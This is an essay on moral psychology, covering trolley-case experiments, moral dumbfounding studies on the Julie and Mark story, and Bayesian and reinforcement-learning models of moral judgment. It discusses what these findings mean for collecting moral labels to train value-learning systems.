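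In *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), the philosopher Joshua May argues that quick moral verdicts can be inferences, as quick judgments often are outside morality. For example, a driver who brakes when a ball rolls into the road has inferred that a child may follow, although she was not aware of any steps. May also relies on evidence that passing feelings have little influence on verdicts, and the disgust replications support this claim. He and Haidt both accept that most verdicts arrive quickly and without conscious steps, but they disagree about whether the hidden process draws conclusions from beliefs.

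Shaun Nichols asks where the principles come from. In *Rational Rules* (2021), he argues that people learn them from evidence, much as a good statistician would. As *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) notes, this work builds on models of how people learn concepts, and it tries to explain why people tend to learn rules about acts and not rules about outcomes. Suppose a child hears adults condemn five things, all of them acts such as hitting or breaking a toy. She considers a narrow rule against causing harm, which covers ten kinds of behaviour, and a broad rule against causing harm or letting it happen, which covers twenty. If adults pick their examples at random from whatever the rule forbids, then

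$$\frac{P(\text{five acts} \mid \text{narrow rule})}{P(\text{five acts} \mid \text{broad rule})} = \frac{(1/10)^5}{(1/20)^5} = 32$$

Five examples that are all acts are 32 times as likely under the narrow rule, so the child has good reason to adopt it, even though nobody told her that letting harm happen is less serious. But her conclusion depends on the assumption that the examples are random. Adults may mention acts because acts are easier to notice, in which case she has learned a rule that nobody meant to teach. A language model trained on a list of condemned acts could make the same mistake.

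### Four men and a boxcar

Cushman and colleagues wanted to know which principles people use and whether they can state them. They tested three: that harm is worse when someone causes it by acting than by failing to act, when it is the means to a goal and not a side effect, and when it involves physical contact with the victim. They wrote 18 pairs of scenarios, six for each principle, in which the two scenarios differed in only one respect. Four of the scenarios show how this works:

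- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar. The man's body slows it, which saves five people.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but he leaves it alone so that the man will slow the boxcar. Comparing him with Evan tests the action principle.
- Frank pushes the man off with his own hands. Comparing him with Evan tests the contact principle.
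- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track and, as a side effect, drops the man in front of it. Comparing him with Evan tests the intention principle.

The researchers analysed ratings from 332 visitors to a website, who scored each act or omission from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). In 17 of the 18 pairs, average ratings differed significantly in the expected direction. The visitors then saw up to five pairs of their own verdicts side by side and explained why they had judged one case worse. Coders accepted an explanation as sufficient if it named any factual difference that could account for the two verdicts.

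| Harm is worse if it is | Average gap in ratings | Sufficient explanation | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference | Blamed a slip or added facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| done by acting | 0.89 | 81% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| a means to a goal | 0.46 | 32% | 22% | 17% | 29% |
| done by contact | 0.47 | 60% | 4% | 13% | 32% |

(An explanation could fall into more than one column.)

Kohlberg's picture fits the action principle fairly well, because most people could state it. It fails for the intention principle, which shaped people's verdicts even though fewer than a third of their explanations could account for the pattern. When explaining their verdicts, some people said they must have pressed the wrong button. A quarter of the participants had formally studied moral philosophy, so the general public might be worse at explaining their verdicts.

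In the contact cases, people could usually say that contact was the difference, but some then rejected it as a reason for judging the cases differently. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing". Cushman and colleagues suggest that people judged intuitively, worked out their principle when they saw the two cases together, and decided that it was morally irrelevant. If so, a side-by-side comparison can help a learner separate an influence on verdicts from a value, contrary to the sceptical argument's third premise.

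The researchers think intuition best explains the intention principle, so they do not present these findings as settling the debate in rationalism's favour. They reject both Kohlberg's view and Mikhail's proposal of a single grammar-like mechanism, and propose several systems instead. For someone using the labels, the useful finding is that verdicts depend systematically on features of the case, even when the person judging cannot explain how.

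### How well the principles have held up

Later research has weakened the case for the intention principle in particular. Feltz and Joshua May pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants, including the 2006 study, in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (2017). People judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but the size of the difference depended mainly on whether the harm involved personal contact.

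Feltz and May describe a pair of cases without that complication. A man stands on a looping side track, and diverting a trolley onto it saves five people. In one version his body stops the trolley, so his death is the means of saving them. In the other, a boulder behind him would stop it anyway. In one early study, 48% of people judged the diversion permissible when his body was needed and 62% when the boulder was there. In another, the figures were 56% and 72%. Two later studies found no difference between the versions, with 89% permitting the diversion in both versions in one study and 77% in the other.

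Other studies support some version of the principle. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) collected verdicts on double effect from a large web sample. FORRT's catalogue of replications, in an entry with the same title, reports that a later project found the effect at about half its original size (1.35 standard deviations, down from 2.50). The effect is still very large, but physical contact probably accounts for much of it, because the comparison was between pushing a man and diverting a trolley. *To beckon or not to beckon*, a study whose methods reviewers approved in advance, found that verdicts are influenced both by personal force and by whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

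Ziano, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm*, repeated a related experiment in which an official wants to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next liver transplant. He can lower the man's priority score by 20 points or raise everyone else's by 20. Both methods produce the same queue, yet on average people thought lowering his score was worse. The effect in this scenario was 0.55 standard deviations among students in Hong Kong and 0.24 among American online workers. The original study had reported 0.70 across eight scenarios.

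Evidence for the contact principle is stronger. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries to test a closely related idea, personal force, which means that the agent kills with his own physical effort. People in Eastern, Southern and Western countries found it less acceptable to sacrifice someone by personal force. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.59 standard deviations in the main analysis, compared with at most 0.11 for passing disgust. That analysis excluded about 81% of the people recruited, often because they already knew such dilemmas, but the result also held when the researchers included the people who knew them. Personal force also seemed to make intention matter more, but the evidence for this was strong only in Western countries.

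Personal force is therefore a better candidate than disgust for the large, shared influence on which the sceptical argument depends. Whether that influence is a systematic error depends on whether people would endorse it. Someone might endorse it because they think a man willing to push a stranger to his death is more dangerous than one willing to pull a lever.

### One verdict, two sets of values

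If the rationalists are right, a verdict comes from both a person's principles and their beliefs. Kim and colleagues make a similar point about ethical reasoning. Even "thou shalt not kill" applies to an act only if the act is a killing, which is a question of fact. A label records the verdict but doesn't show what the principles and the beliefs each contributed.

Suppose a hospital clerk reads her neighbour's medical file out of curiosity. Nora and Omar both label this "wrong". Nora thinks the clerk will probably gossip and the neighbour will get hurt. Omar objects because the clerk broke a rule of confidentiality, whatever happens next. A simple model covers both of them. A person condemns the act if

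$$h \cdot p + r \cdot b > 1$$

where $p$ is how likely the person thinks harm is, $b$ is 1 if the act breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and $h$ and $r$ are the weights the person gives to harm and to the rule. Say that Nora has $h = 3$ and $r = 0$, and puts the chance of harm at 0.5. Omar has $h = 0$ and $r = 1.5$. Both reach a total of 1.5 and condemn the clerk.

To tell them apart, suppose that the file belongs to a man who died long ago and left no family. Nora now sees almost no chance of harm, so her total falls to about zero and she has no objection. Omar's total is still 1.5, so he still objects. Now suppose instead that the neighbour had given the whole office permission to read her file, without foreseeing the gossip. The harm remains but there is no breach, so Nora would still object and Omar would not.

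The difference would matter to a machine that learned from either of them. If a hospital's AI system could read patients' files with no chance of anyone finding out or being harmed, Nora's values would allow it and Omar's would not. More labels on ordinary cases of snooping would not help the machine distinguish between these values, because snooping usually both breaks a rule and risks harm.

People with the same values can also disagree. Priya shares Nora's weights but thinks the clerk will keep quiet, and puts the chance of harm at 0.2. Her total is 0.6, so she labels the act acceptable. A learner that ignored beliefs would infer that she cares less than Nora about the neighbour. Also asking each rater what she thinks will happen could prevent this mistake.

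Test cases like the dead man's file work only if people accept the facts as given. In the 2006 study, some participants assumed that a harm would not occur even though the scenario stated that it would. Nora might likewise suspect that the man had a secret daughter and condemn the clerk on the daughter's behalf. In the data, her verdict would look the same as Omar's. The same problem arises with harmless incest, where researchers have long disputed whether people who condemn the act really believe that it is harmless.

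### From judgments back to weights

The Nora and Omar example shows how to infer weights from verdicts. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) presents a full mathematical model of this kind of inference. It proposes that children do something similar when they learn morality from the people around them, and suggests that machines could too.

The model represents a person's morality as a set of weights on other people's interests. Person $i$ assigns an outcome the utility

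$$U_i = (1-\gamma_i)R_i + \gamma_i \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_{ij} R_j$$

where $R_j$ is the welfare that person $j$ gets from the outcome, $\gamma_i$ is how much $i$ cares about others as opposed to herself, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much she cares about $j$ in particular. A learner that estimated every $\alpha_{ij}$ separately would have to start again with each new person, so the model derives them from general principles:

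$$\alpha_{ij} = \phi_{ij} + \sum_p w_i^p f^p(i,j)$$

Here $f^p(i,j)$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ have relationship $p$ and 0 if they don't, and $w_i^p$ is the weight $i$ gives to that relationship. The six relationships are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (people who help each other) and indirect reciprocity (members of a wider cooperative community). The weights add up to one, and $\gamma_i$ is one minus the weight on self. The extra term $\phi_{ij}$ covers personal feelings that no principle explains, such as love for a particular friend.

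As in the Bradley-Terry model, choices are partly random. Option $a$ has a probability proportional to $e^{\beta U_i(a)}$, where a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. Bayes' rule then favours the weights that would have made the observed judgments likely.

Suppose Ruth must say who should receive help that would give her brother 10 units of welfare or a stranger 15. She gains nothing either way. The learner considers two hypotheses about Ruth. In both, she puts a weight of 0.4 on herself, so $\gamma = 0.6$. The learner sets $\beta = 1$ and ignores special feelings. Both recipients count as members of the group "all people", and the brother also counts as kin.

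| Possible Ruth | Weight on kin | Weight on all people | Utility if brother is helped | Utility if stranger is helped | Chance she picks her brother |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family-first | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.8 | 86% |
| Impartial | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 15 = 4.5 | 29% |

Ruth picks her brother. If the learner began with no opinion about which Ruth it was observing, the probability that she puts family first is now

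$$\frac{0.86 \times 0.5}{0.86 \times 0.5 + 0.29 \times 0.5} \approx 0.75$$

Three such judgments would raise it to about 96%. Even one helps the learner predict Ruth's choices about people she has never mentioned. If the same choice came up between a cousin and a stranger, the learner would, after that one judgment, put the probability that she favours the cousin at about 71%, up from 57% before she answered.

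The full model also assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, so evidence about one person informs guesses about the others. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested it on a simulated society of 20 agents in two groups. Each learner mostly saw decisions by its own kin and group, and it quickly inferred their weights but remained quite unsure about the other group's. Similarly, a dataset that draws on one kind of rater will probably teach a learner those raters' weights quickly but leave it unsure about other people's.

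These simulations show that verdicts can be usable data if the rationalist account is right, but they are not evidence that it is right, because the simulated agents were designed to follow the model. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied a related model to real people's judgments about self-driving cars, again assuming that people add up utilities.

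The basic version of Kleiman-Weiner's model would have trouble with Omar. It contains only welfare, so it would have to explain his verdict as concern for somebody's interests. An extension subtracts a penalty when an act breaks a rule the person cares about, which would let the model represent him. The researchers acknowledge that a learner with too little built-in structure learns slowly and generalizes badly, while one with too much may be unable to represent the values people actually hold.

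Ruth's answer is ambiguous too, because she may adore this brother and care little for her other relatives. The learner would need to ask about the cousin to find out. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues raise the possibility of a machine that looks for such ambiguous cases and asks about them, which seems a better use of a rater's time than labeling another hundred easy cases.

### Did the principle cause the verdict?

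Critics of rationalism can point out that people are bad at identifying their own principles. Cushman and colleagues' results on the intention principle are clear evidence of this. Even the 81% success rate for the action principle is weaker evidence for rationalism than it seems, because people may have worked out the principle only when they saw their two verdicts side by side. Cushman and colleagues admit that their method is better at ruling out conscious reasoning than at confirming it.

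This objection damages Kohlberg's account, but Mikhail and May can accept it. They would tell an engineer to infer principles from patterns of verdicts across carefully matched cases, and to treat people's explanations as weaker evidence. Kleiman-Weiner's model works this way and doesn't use Ruth's stated reasons. But this means the engineer can't easily check the model by asking Ruth. If the model infers that she puts family first and she says she doesn't, either could be wrong.

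A more serious problem is that a principle can fit someone's verdicts without having caused them. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" only for a factor that consistently shifts verdicts, without assuming how it does so. Cushman and Young (2011) later found evidence that the distinctions between acting and not acting, and between means and side effect, influence moral verdicts through non-moral judgments. For example, people may see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death than Jeff, and then apply a general objection to causing death. In that case, "acting is worse than not acting" describes their verdicts accurately even though they weren't following it as a moral rule.

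A principle that fits the average may not fit individuals. In one action pair, ratings of the two cases differed by an average of 0.26 points, with a standard deviation of 1.87, so many people must have rated the cases equally or in the opposite order. An engineer who built the principle into a model of each rater would misdescribe those people.

Rationalists can partly answer this. The scenarios in each pair differ in only one respect, so the experiments show that this feature affects verdicts, whatever the mechanism. That is enough to predict verdicts on similar cases, but to learn values, the engineer also needs to know why the feature matters. If people condemn Evan more than Jeff only because of how they perceive causation, they might drop the distinction once someone explained this to them, whereas they would probably keep it if they think that killing is worse than letting die. More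 than one set of principles will usually fit the same verdicts, and there are formal proofs about how far this problem extends.

Experimenters can also change how much people reason and see whether their verdicts change. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 917 participants, in which some people thought about their reasons and others relied on intuition. Those who thought about reasons were more likely to oppose actions that caused harm and to support actions that prevented it. An earlier experiment prompted reflection indirectly, by giving people trick questions before the dilemmas, and reported a shift towards saving the greater number. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two failed attempts to repeat it. Direct instructions to think about reasons therefore seem able to change some verdicts,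 but most raters work without such instructions, and these experiments don't show how much people reason unprompted.

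## Moral dumbfounding: do people hold verdicts without reasons?

Another way to test whether a verdict depends on reasons is to rebut them and see whether the person gives up the verdict. Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000), in *Moral dumbfounding*, tried this in interviews with about 30 students at the University of Virginia. They used "morally dumbfounded" for people who stuck to a verdict while admitting, or showing, that they had no reason for it.

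Their best-known story is about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on summer vacation from college. One night in a cabin in France, they decide to have sex, thinking it would be interesting and fun. Julie is already on the pill, and Mark uses a condom. They enjoy it but decide not to do it again, and they keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The students said whether this was OK and gave their reasons, and the interviewer argued against any reasons for condemning it. The interviewer mainly replied that nobody had come to harm and that an act isn't wrong just because it is disgusting.

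At the start 20% of the students called the act acceptable, and by the end 32% did. Haidt reported that many people ended by saying something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". He took this as support for his view that intuition comes first, because if a flash of revulsion produces the verdict, people should hold to it even after they run out of reasons.

Some of the 68% who still objected at the end may have had reasons and just found the rebuttals weak. The study had only about 30 students, so the shift from 20% to 32% was about four people. It was published in a departmental series at Lund University and never in a journal, yet for almost two decades it was the main evidence that dumbfounding exists.

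### Did they believe the story?

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that many people don't believe the siblings escaped harm. They asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students readily believed that the siblings would keep their secret (83 on average). They doubted that the pair would never do it again (37), that the relationship wouldn't suffer (25), and that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20). Every student rated at least one of these at 40 or lower.

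A careful reader can have these doubts. The story ends with the siblings feeling closer but doesn't cover the rest of their lives, so a reader can expect Julie to regret that night when she is 30 without contradicting the text.

Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as in the original study, and 21 of them objected to the act. These students could pick reasons from a list of five, all about harm or possible harm, and add their own. The interviewer went through the siblings' precautions and told them it was a given that "no harm has occurred or will occur". None of those who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they cited fell from 2.04 to 0.28. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose an option for people who had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong.

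All 21 participants looked dumbfounded, but when the researchers asked whether they could believe there would be no bad consequences, all of them said no. Seventeen had given answers that clearly conflicted, and when the researchers pointed this out, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Six couldn't explain why they had dropped them. Most of the others said they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm. The interview had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed.

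The students also gave up reasons that the interviewer hadn't rebutted. Some had objected that the act could have caused harm, which was true even if no harm followed. Royzman and colleagues point out that we still condemn drunk driving when the driver gets home safely. Ten students had appealed to a moral rule, which the absence of harm doesn't rebut, yet seven of them went on to say that they had no strong reason.

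Thinking about risk seems to make verdicts harsher. In an online experiment, 329 people read a version of the story in which Julie and Mark are cousins. Some then read three ways the night could have caused harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. The others read three irrelevant ways it could have been different, such as taking place in Switzerland. On a scale from 1 to 7, wrongness averaged 5.04 in the first group and 4.57 in the second. The effect is modest (0.23 standard deviations), and even the second group leaned towards condemning the cousins. But the difference is hard to explain if reasons have no influence on verdicts about taboo acts.

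### From 68% to 2%

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who condemn the siblings without any reason. They followed 53 students over a semester. About 68% said at the start that the act was not OK. Four weeks later, they answered whether they could believe that the siblings' relationship and lives would not suffer. They also answered whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone, or even when it harms nobody.

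The researchers treated a student as having no reason to object only if the student believed both that the act was harmless and that harmless norm-breaking was acceptable. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had condemned the siblings. In follow-up interviews, one of the four changed her verdict and another changed her mind about harmless norm-breaking. A third said that by "not OK" he had meant only that society disapproves, and that he didn't disapprove himself. The fourth acknowledged the contradiction and kept his verdict. This left one dumbfounded person out of 53, or about 2%.

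Belief about the siblings' relationship also predicted verdicts in this study, and disgust did not reliably predict them once the analysis took that belief into account. But people may expect harm because they already think the act is wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility, but reply that the beliefs are still sincere. This is a good reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to know what produced the verdict, because a belief formed after the verdict can't have caused it.

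Their own interviews give some reason for caution. Five of the seven students who had no objection to what Julie and Mark did also couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences, so expecting such consequences was evidently not enough to make someone condemn the act.

### Agreeing with a reason and judging by it

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the interviews with four stories and then developed a computer version. After reading counterarguments, participants chose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with the act, it is wrong but they can't think of a reason, or it is wrong and they can give a reason. In the college sample 20% admitted to having no reason, and in an online sample 16% did. The rates rise to 32% and 24% when people who offered only an unsupported declaration, such as "it's just wrong", are included.

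Researchers disagree about whether to count people who say things like "incest is just wrong" as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues think these people are clumsily stating a rule. In their third study, students who wrote such things were more likely to say that breaking a norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. McHugh's group replies that stating a belief is different from giving a reason for it. The rates of dumbfounding are far below 68% whether or not these people are counted.

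Three years later, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues disputed the 2% estimate, arguing that people can agree with a reason without having based their judgment on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John adds that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded anyway, and Pat replies, "Yeah exactly!" Pat may well mean it, but he turned down the swim before he heard about the competition.

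McHugh and colleagues therefore asked people to explain their verdicts in their own words straight after judging the story. They attributed a verdict to harm or to a norm only if the person had both written that reason and agreed with it when asked about it directly. In their largest study, 88 of 502 people (about 18%) said that the siblings' act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. Under the 2015 criteria, only 84 of the 502 counted as lacking a reason to object, and nine of them gave this dumbfounded answer. Under the new criteria, 294 counted as lacking a reason, and 52 of them gave the dumbfounded answer.

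The best evidence against the 2015 criteria comes from the 125 people who saw nothing wrong with the act. Of these, 66 had agreed with a statement that those criteria would treat as someone's reason for condemning it. The new criteria reduced this number to seven. McHugh and colleagues present the drop as a sign of greater accuracy, but it was almost bound to happen, because people explaining why an act is fine rarely write down a reason why it is wrong.

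McHugh and colleagues also checked whether people applied a concern about harm consistently, by asking about boxing and contact sports. In a study of 111 people, only one applied it consistently. This test seems too strict, because someone can object to putting a family at risk without objecting to bruises among willing rugby players. McHugh and colleagues acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about harm.

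Each side can accuse the other of pressuring participants. McHugh and colleagues note that the 2015 count fell from four people to one only after an interviewer had pointed out their inconsistencies. The complaint is fair, but without those interviews, the man who was only reporting society's disapproval would have counted as dumbfounded. The computer task has no interviewer, but just before participants choose an answer, they read that Julie and Mark didn't harm anyone. Some of them may take this as an instruction to ignore harm. The true rate of dumbfounding for this story is probably between 2% and 18%, and a more precise estimate would require a method that neither prompts nor discourages reasons.

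### Other countries, other stories

Until recently, all the participants in this research came from Western countries. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave the computer task to students in China, Indians with university degrees, and a mixed group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Students at a university in Dubai helped recruit the mixed group, and the researchers replaced the two stories most likely to offend it. The table gives the share of people who said that an act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason.

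| Story | China | India | Mainly Middle East and North Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings have sex | 17% (7 of 42) | 18% (33 of 181) | not used |
| Lab assistant eats part of a donated corpse | 31% (13 of 42) | 24% (44 of 181) | not used |
| Family eats its dead dog | not used | not used | 19% (41 of 215) |
| Son breaks a promise to visit his mother's grave | not used | not used | 10% (22 of 225) |
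| Man steals a drug to save his wife | 19% (8 of 42) | 11% (20 of 181) | 14% (30 of 211) |
| Someone pushes a man off a bridge to save five | 21% (9 of 42) | 26% (47 of 181) | 23% (48 of 210) |

In a further Chinese sample of 123 people, 38% gave this answer to the corpse story. Nearly everyone in these samples was recruited through a university, so none of the samples represents its country, but they do show that dumbfounded answers are not confined to Western students.

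The bridge story is the most puzzling, because the push kills a man, which is an obvious reason to condemn it. The quarter of Indian participants who said they couldn't think of a reason had probably thought of this one, but they had read arguments in favour of the push and couldn't say why saving five people didn't justify it. If so, "I can't think of a reason" sometimes means "I can't answer your argument", and it could mean the same when people say it about Julie and Mark. McHugh and colleagues consider a related worry, that people might choose this answer because they lack confidence in their reasons. They reply that people find it unpleasant to admit they have no reason, so the measure is more likely to undercount dumbfounded people than to overcount them.

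In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023), a preregistered study of 1,686 people, participants given an extra mental task offered fewer reasons and were dumbfounded more often, but their verdicts didn't change. Haidt's model predicts this pattern. According to the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, Haidt and Björklund described a similar result in 2008, from a study they had left out of their earlier write-up. The effect may not be robust, however, because the extra task interfered with finding reasons in only two of the four experiments of this kind that McHugh and others had run.

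Even if dumbfounding is a robust effect, reasons may still have helped form the verdict. A person might have forgotten an argument that persuaded her years ago. McHugh's doctoral thesis, *Moral Dumbfounding and Moral Judgement*, reports seven studies that found only weak support for existing explanations of the effect, so treating dumbfounding as proof of any one account of moral judgment would be premature.

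### What a learner would conclude

Suppose a rater named Carla labels what Julie and Mark did "wrong" and truly can't state a reason. She may still be expressing a value. Perhaps she cares about siblings being able to trust each other in a way that sex would spoil, and has never put this into words. The boxcar experiments showed that people's verdicts can follow a principle they can't state. But she may instead feel an aversion that is useful in most families but that she would set aside in this case if she thought about it. A machine should learn from her label in the first case but not in the second, where the label is an error, and her inability to state a reason doesn't show which case it is.

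A different problem arises if Carla doesn't believe the story. In the model used for Nora and Omar, a person condemns an act if her concerns about harm and about broken rules add up to more than 1. Suppose Carla cares only about harm, gives it a weight of 2, and puts the chance of harm at 0.8. Her total is 1.6, so she condemns the act. A learner that assumes the story is true sets the chance of harm to zero. It can then explain her verdict only by giving her a weight above 1 on a rule she doesn't hold, one against incest even when nobody gets hurt.

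We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that people who hold the rule condemn the siblings 95% of the time. People who care only about harm condemn them 95% of the time if they expect harm and 5% of the time if they don't. A learner that starts with even odds and assumes that everyone believes the story will be 95% sure, after one condemnation, that the rater holds the rule. But in Royzman and colleagues' third study, 68% of students did not accept that the siblings would escape bad consequences. If the learner allows for this, people who care only about harm will condemn the act with probability $0.68 \times 0.95 + 0.32 \times 0.05 \approx 0.66$, and its confidence that the rater holds the rule becomes

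$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.66} \approx 0.59$$

The label is weak evidence, and collecting more labels won't help a learner that ignores raters' disbelief that the act was harmless. If every rater cared only about harm, about 66% would still condemn the siblings, and the learner would infer that roughly two-thirds of people object to incest even when it is harmless. If it generalized from this, it might interfere with other harmless private behaviour because it infers that people want it to.

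Even raters who believe the whole story, including that no harm followed, may object that Julie and Mark took a risk. The learner therefore needs information about how dangerous the act seemed when the siblings decided to do it, as well as how it turned out.

### What a dataset would have to record

A verdict and a copy of the story are not enough to tell these cases apart. For stories with surprising stipulations, a dataset would also need:

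- Whose view the verdict expresses. Royzman and colleagues found out only in an interview that one student's "not OK" described society's opinion and not his own.
- The rater's reasons in her own words, before she sees a list or a counterargument. (Whether to train a model on those reasons is a separate question.)
- Whether she believes each stipulated fact that matters, and how likely harm seemed at the time of the act.
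- Whether she had no reason from the start, or had one and gave it up when someone argued with her.
- Her verdict on a matched story that removes the reason she gave. For Carla, this could be a version in which Julie and Mark, now in their seventies, look back on a long and happy friendship.

If Carla believes the longer version and withdraws her objection, she probably objected because of harm. If she believes it, sees no risk in what they did and still objects, her objection more likely comes from a rule or an aversion, and someone would have to find out whether she stands by it on reflection. If she doesn't believe the longer version either, her verdict remains ambiguous, and the dataset should mark it as ambiguous.

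The order of the questions also matters. Asking about harm first may make the verdict harsher, as happened when people read about the cousins' risks. Asking for the verdict first gives people a reason to report beliefs that justify it. Royzman and colleagues waited four weeks between the two questions, which few companies would do for every label. A company could instead ask half the raters about harm first and the other half for their verdict first, then compare the answers.

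## Verdicts as learned habits or approximate agreements

Several psychologists explain moral verdicts as products of past learning or as rough guesses at what people would agree to. If Carla condemns Julie and Mark out of an aversion she can't explain, her aversion may reflect what she has seen happen in families, or terms that people around her agreed on long ago. On these accounts, a quick, unexplained verdict can still carry a lot of information, provided that the case resembles the ones the person learned from.

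### The switch and the footbridge

These accounts grew out of the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, which he built around two imaginary cases. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of flipping the switch, but only a small minority approve of the push, though both acts kill one person to save five.

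Greene proposed that two processes produce these verdicts. Slow, controlled reasoning about the number of lives leads people to favour saving the five in both cases. A fast, emotional process makes people recoil from violence at close quarters, which turns them against the push but has little effect on their judgment of the switch. The footbridge case feels like a dilemma because the two processes conflict.

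Cushman (2013) reviewed the evidence for this theory. When people favour saving the greater number, brain scans show more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region that supports controlled thinking. Giving people a second mental task slowed these verdicts in one experiment and made them less common in another. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, like the patients Haidt described, are more willing than others to approve of acts like the push.

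The evidence now looks more mixed. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues cite four studies in which time pressure or mental load shifted verdicts as Greene predicts, one that found no effect and one that found the opposite. Activity in a brain region is also weak evidence of a particular kind of thinking, because most regions have several functions. And in the experiments on reflection described earlier, people who thought about their reasons became more opposed to acts that cause harm, which fits poorly with Greene's theory that careful thought favours counting lives.

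Cushman objected, more fundamentally, that emotion and reason can't be what separates the two processes. The counting process depends on feeling, because knowing that five is more than one won't move anybody who doesn't care about the five. The recoil also depends on information, because it has to distinguish a push from a switch, and harm as a means from harm as a side effect. He says even the theory's supporters regard the contrast as a placeholder.

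Greene has changed his mind about part of the theory too. He once suggested that the recoil was an innate response to causing harm in person. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017), he writes that he has become increasingly convinced that learning plays the dominant role, though he still thinks that two processes compete.

### A stored aversion

Cushman took his replacement for emotion and reason from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and punishments. One family of methods is model-based. The system builds a map of what leads to what, works out the likely consequences of each available act and picks the best. The other family is model-free. The system stores one number for each act in each kind of situation and adjusts it after every outcome:

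$$V_{\text{new}} = V_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(r - V_{\text{old}})$$

Here $V$ is the stored value of the act, $r$ is how good or bad the latest outcome was, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If the stored value is 1.3 and the outcome is worth 2.0, the value might rise to 1.5. Value also passes back from an act to the one that usually precedes it, so the first step towards a bad outcome eventually gets a bad value too. The system keeps no record of what made the outcomes good or bad.

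Suppose a girl named Lucy sees or takes part in 100 shoves, and 90 of them hurt somebody. If a harmful outcome scores −1 and a harmless one scores 0, then with $\alpha = 0.1$ her stored value for shoving settles near −0.9.

Years later, Lucy reads a story about a film set. A stunt performer asks a colleague to shove her off a platform onto an airbag, and the story says that she lands safely and nobody gets hurt. If Lucy works out the consequences, the chance of harm is zero and so is the value of the shove. Her stored value is still about −0.9, because the sentence about the safe landing doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. Even if she treats the story as one more harmless shove, the value only moves to

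$$-0.9 + 0.1 \times (0 + 0.9) = -0.81$$

She would need seven harmless shoves in a row to cut her aversion by half.

| Act | Stored value | Value from working out consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Shoving someone in a playground | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Shoving the stunt performer onto the airbag | −0.9 | 0 |
| Flipping a switch that, the story says, will kill a stranger | about 0 | −1 |

In the playground the two methods agree, and the stored value saves Lucy the trouble of thinking. On the film set it makes a harmless act seem wrong. With the switch it makes the opposite error. Switches have hardly ever hurt anyone in her experience, so the stored value doesn't make a lethal act seem wrong. Cushman uses this to explain the two trolley cases, since pushing, unlike flipping a switch, is a typical way of hurting people.

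Stored values depend on context. Swinging a hammer at a nail and swinging it at a shin have separate values, although the movement is the same. A stunt coordinator who has watched hundreds of safe falls would therefore have a separate, milder value for shoves on film sets, which Lucy hasn't learned because she is new there.

### Sated rats and fake guns

Animals show the same pattern. Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it loses interest, and then return it to the lever. Depending on the conditions, the rat either keeps pressing for food it no longer wants or stops, which suggests that rats can use both methods.

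In one experiment, Cushman and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend violence, such as firing a replica gun at the experimenter's face or hammering a "leg" that was a plastic pipe under the trousers. This constricted participants' blood vessels, a sign of aversion, more than watching someone else do the same thing or making similar harmless movements did. Participants presumably wouldn't have pulled the trigger if they had expected to hurt anybody. If they had been reacting to an imagined bloody outcome, watching should have upset them as much as doing. Most of them had presumably never shot anyone, so Cushman adds that people can also acquire stored values from films or from what others tell them.

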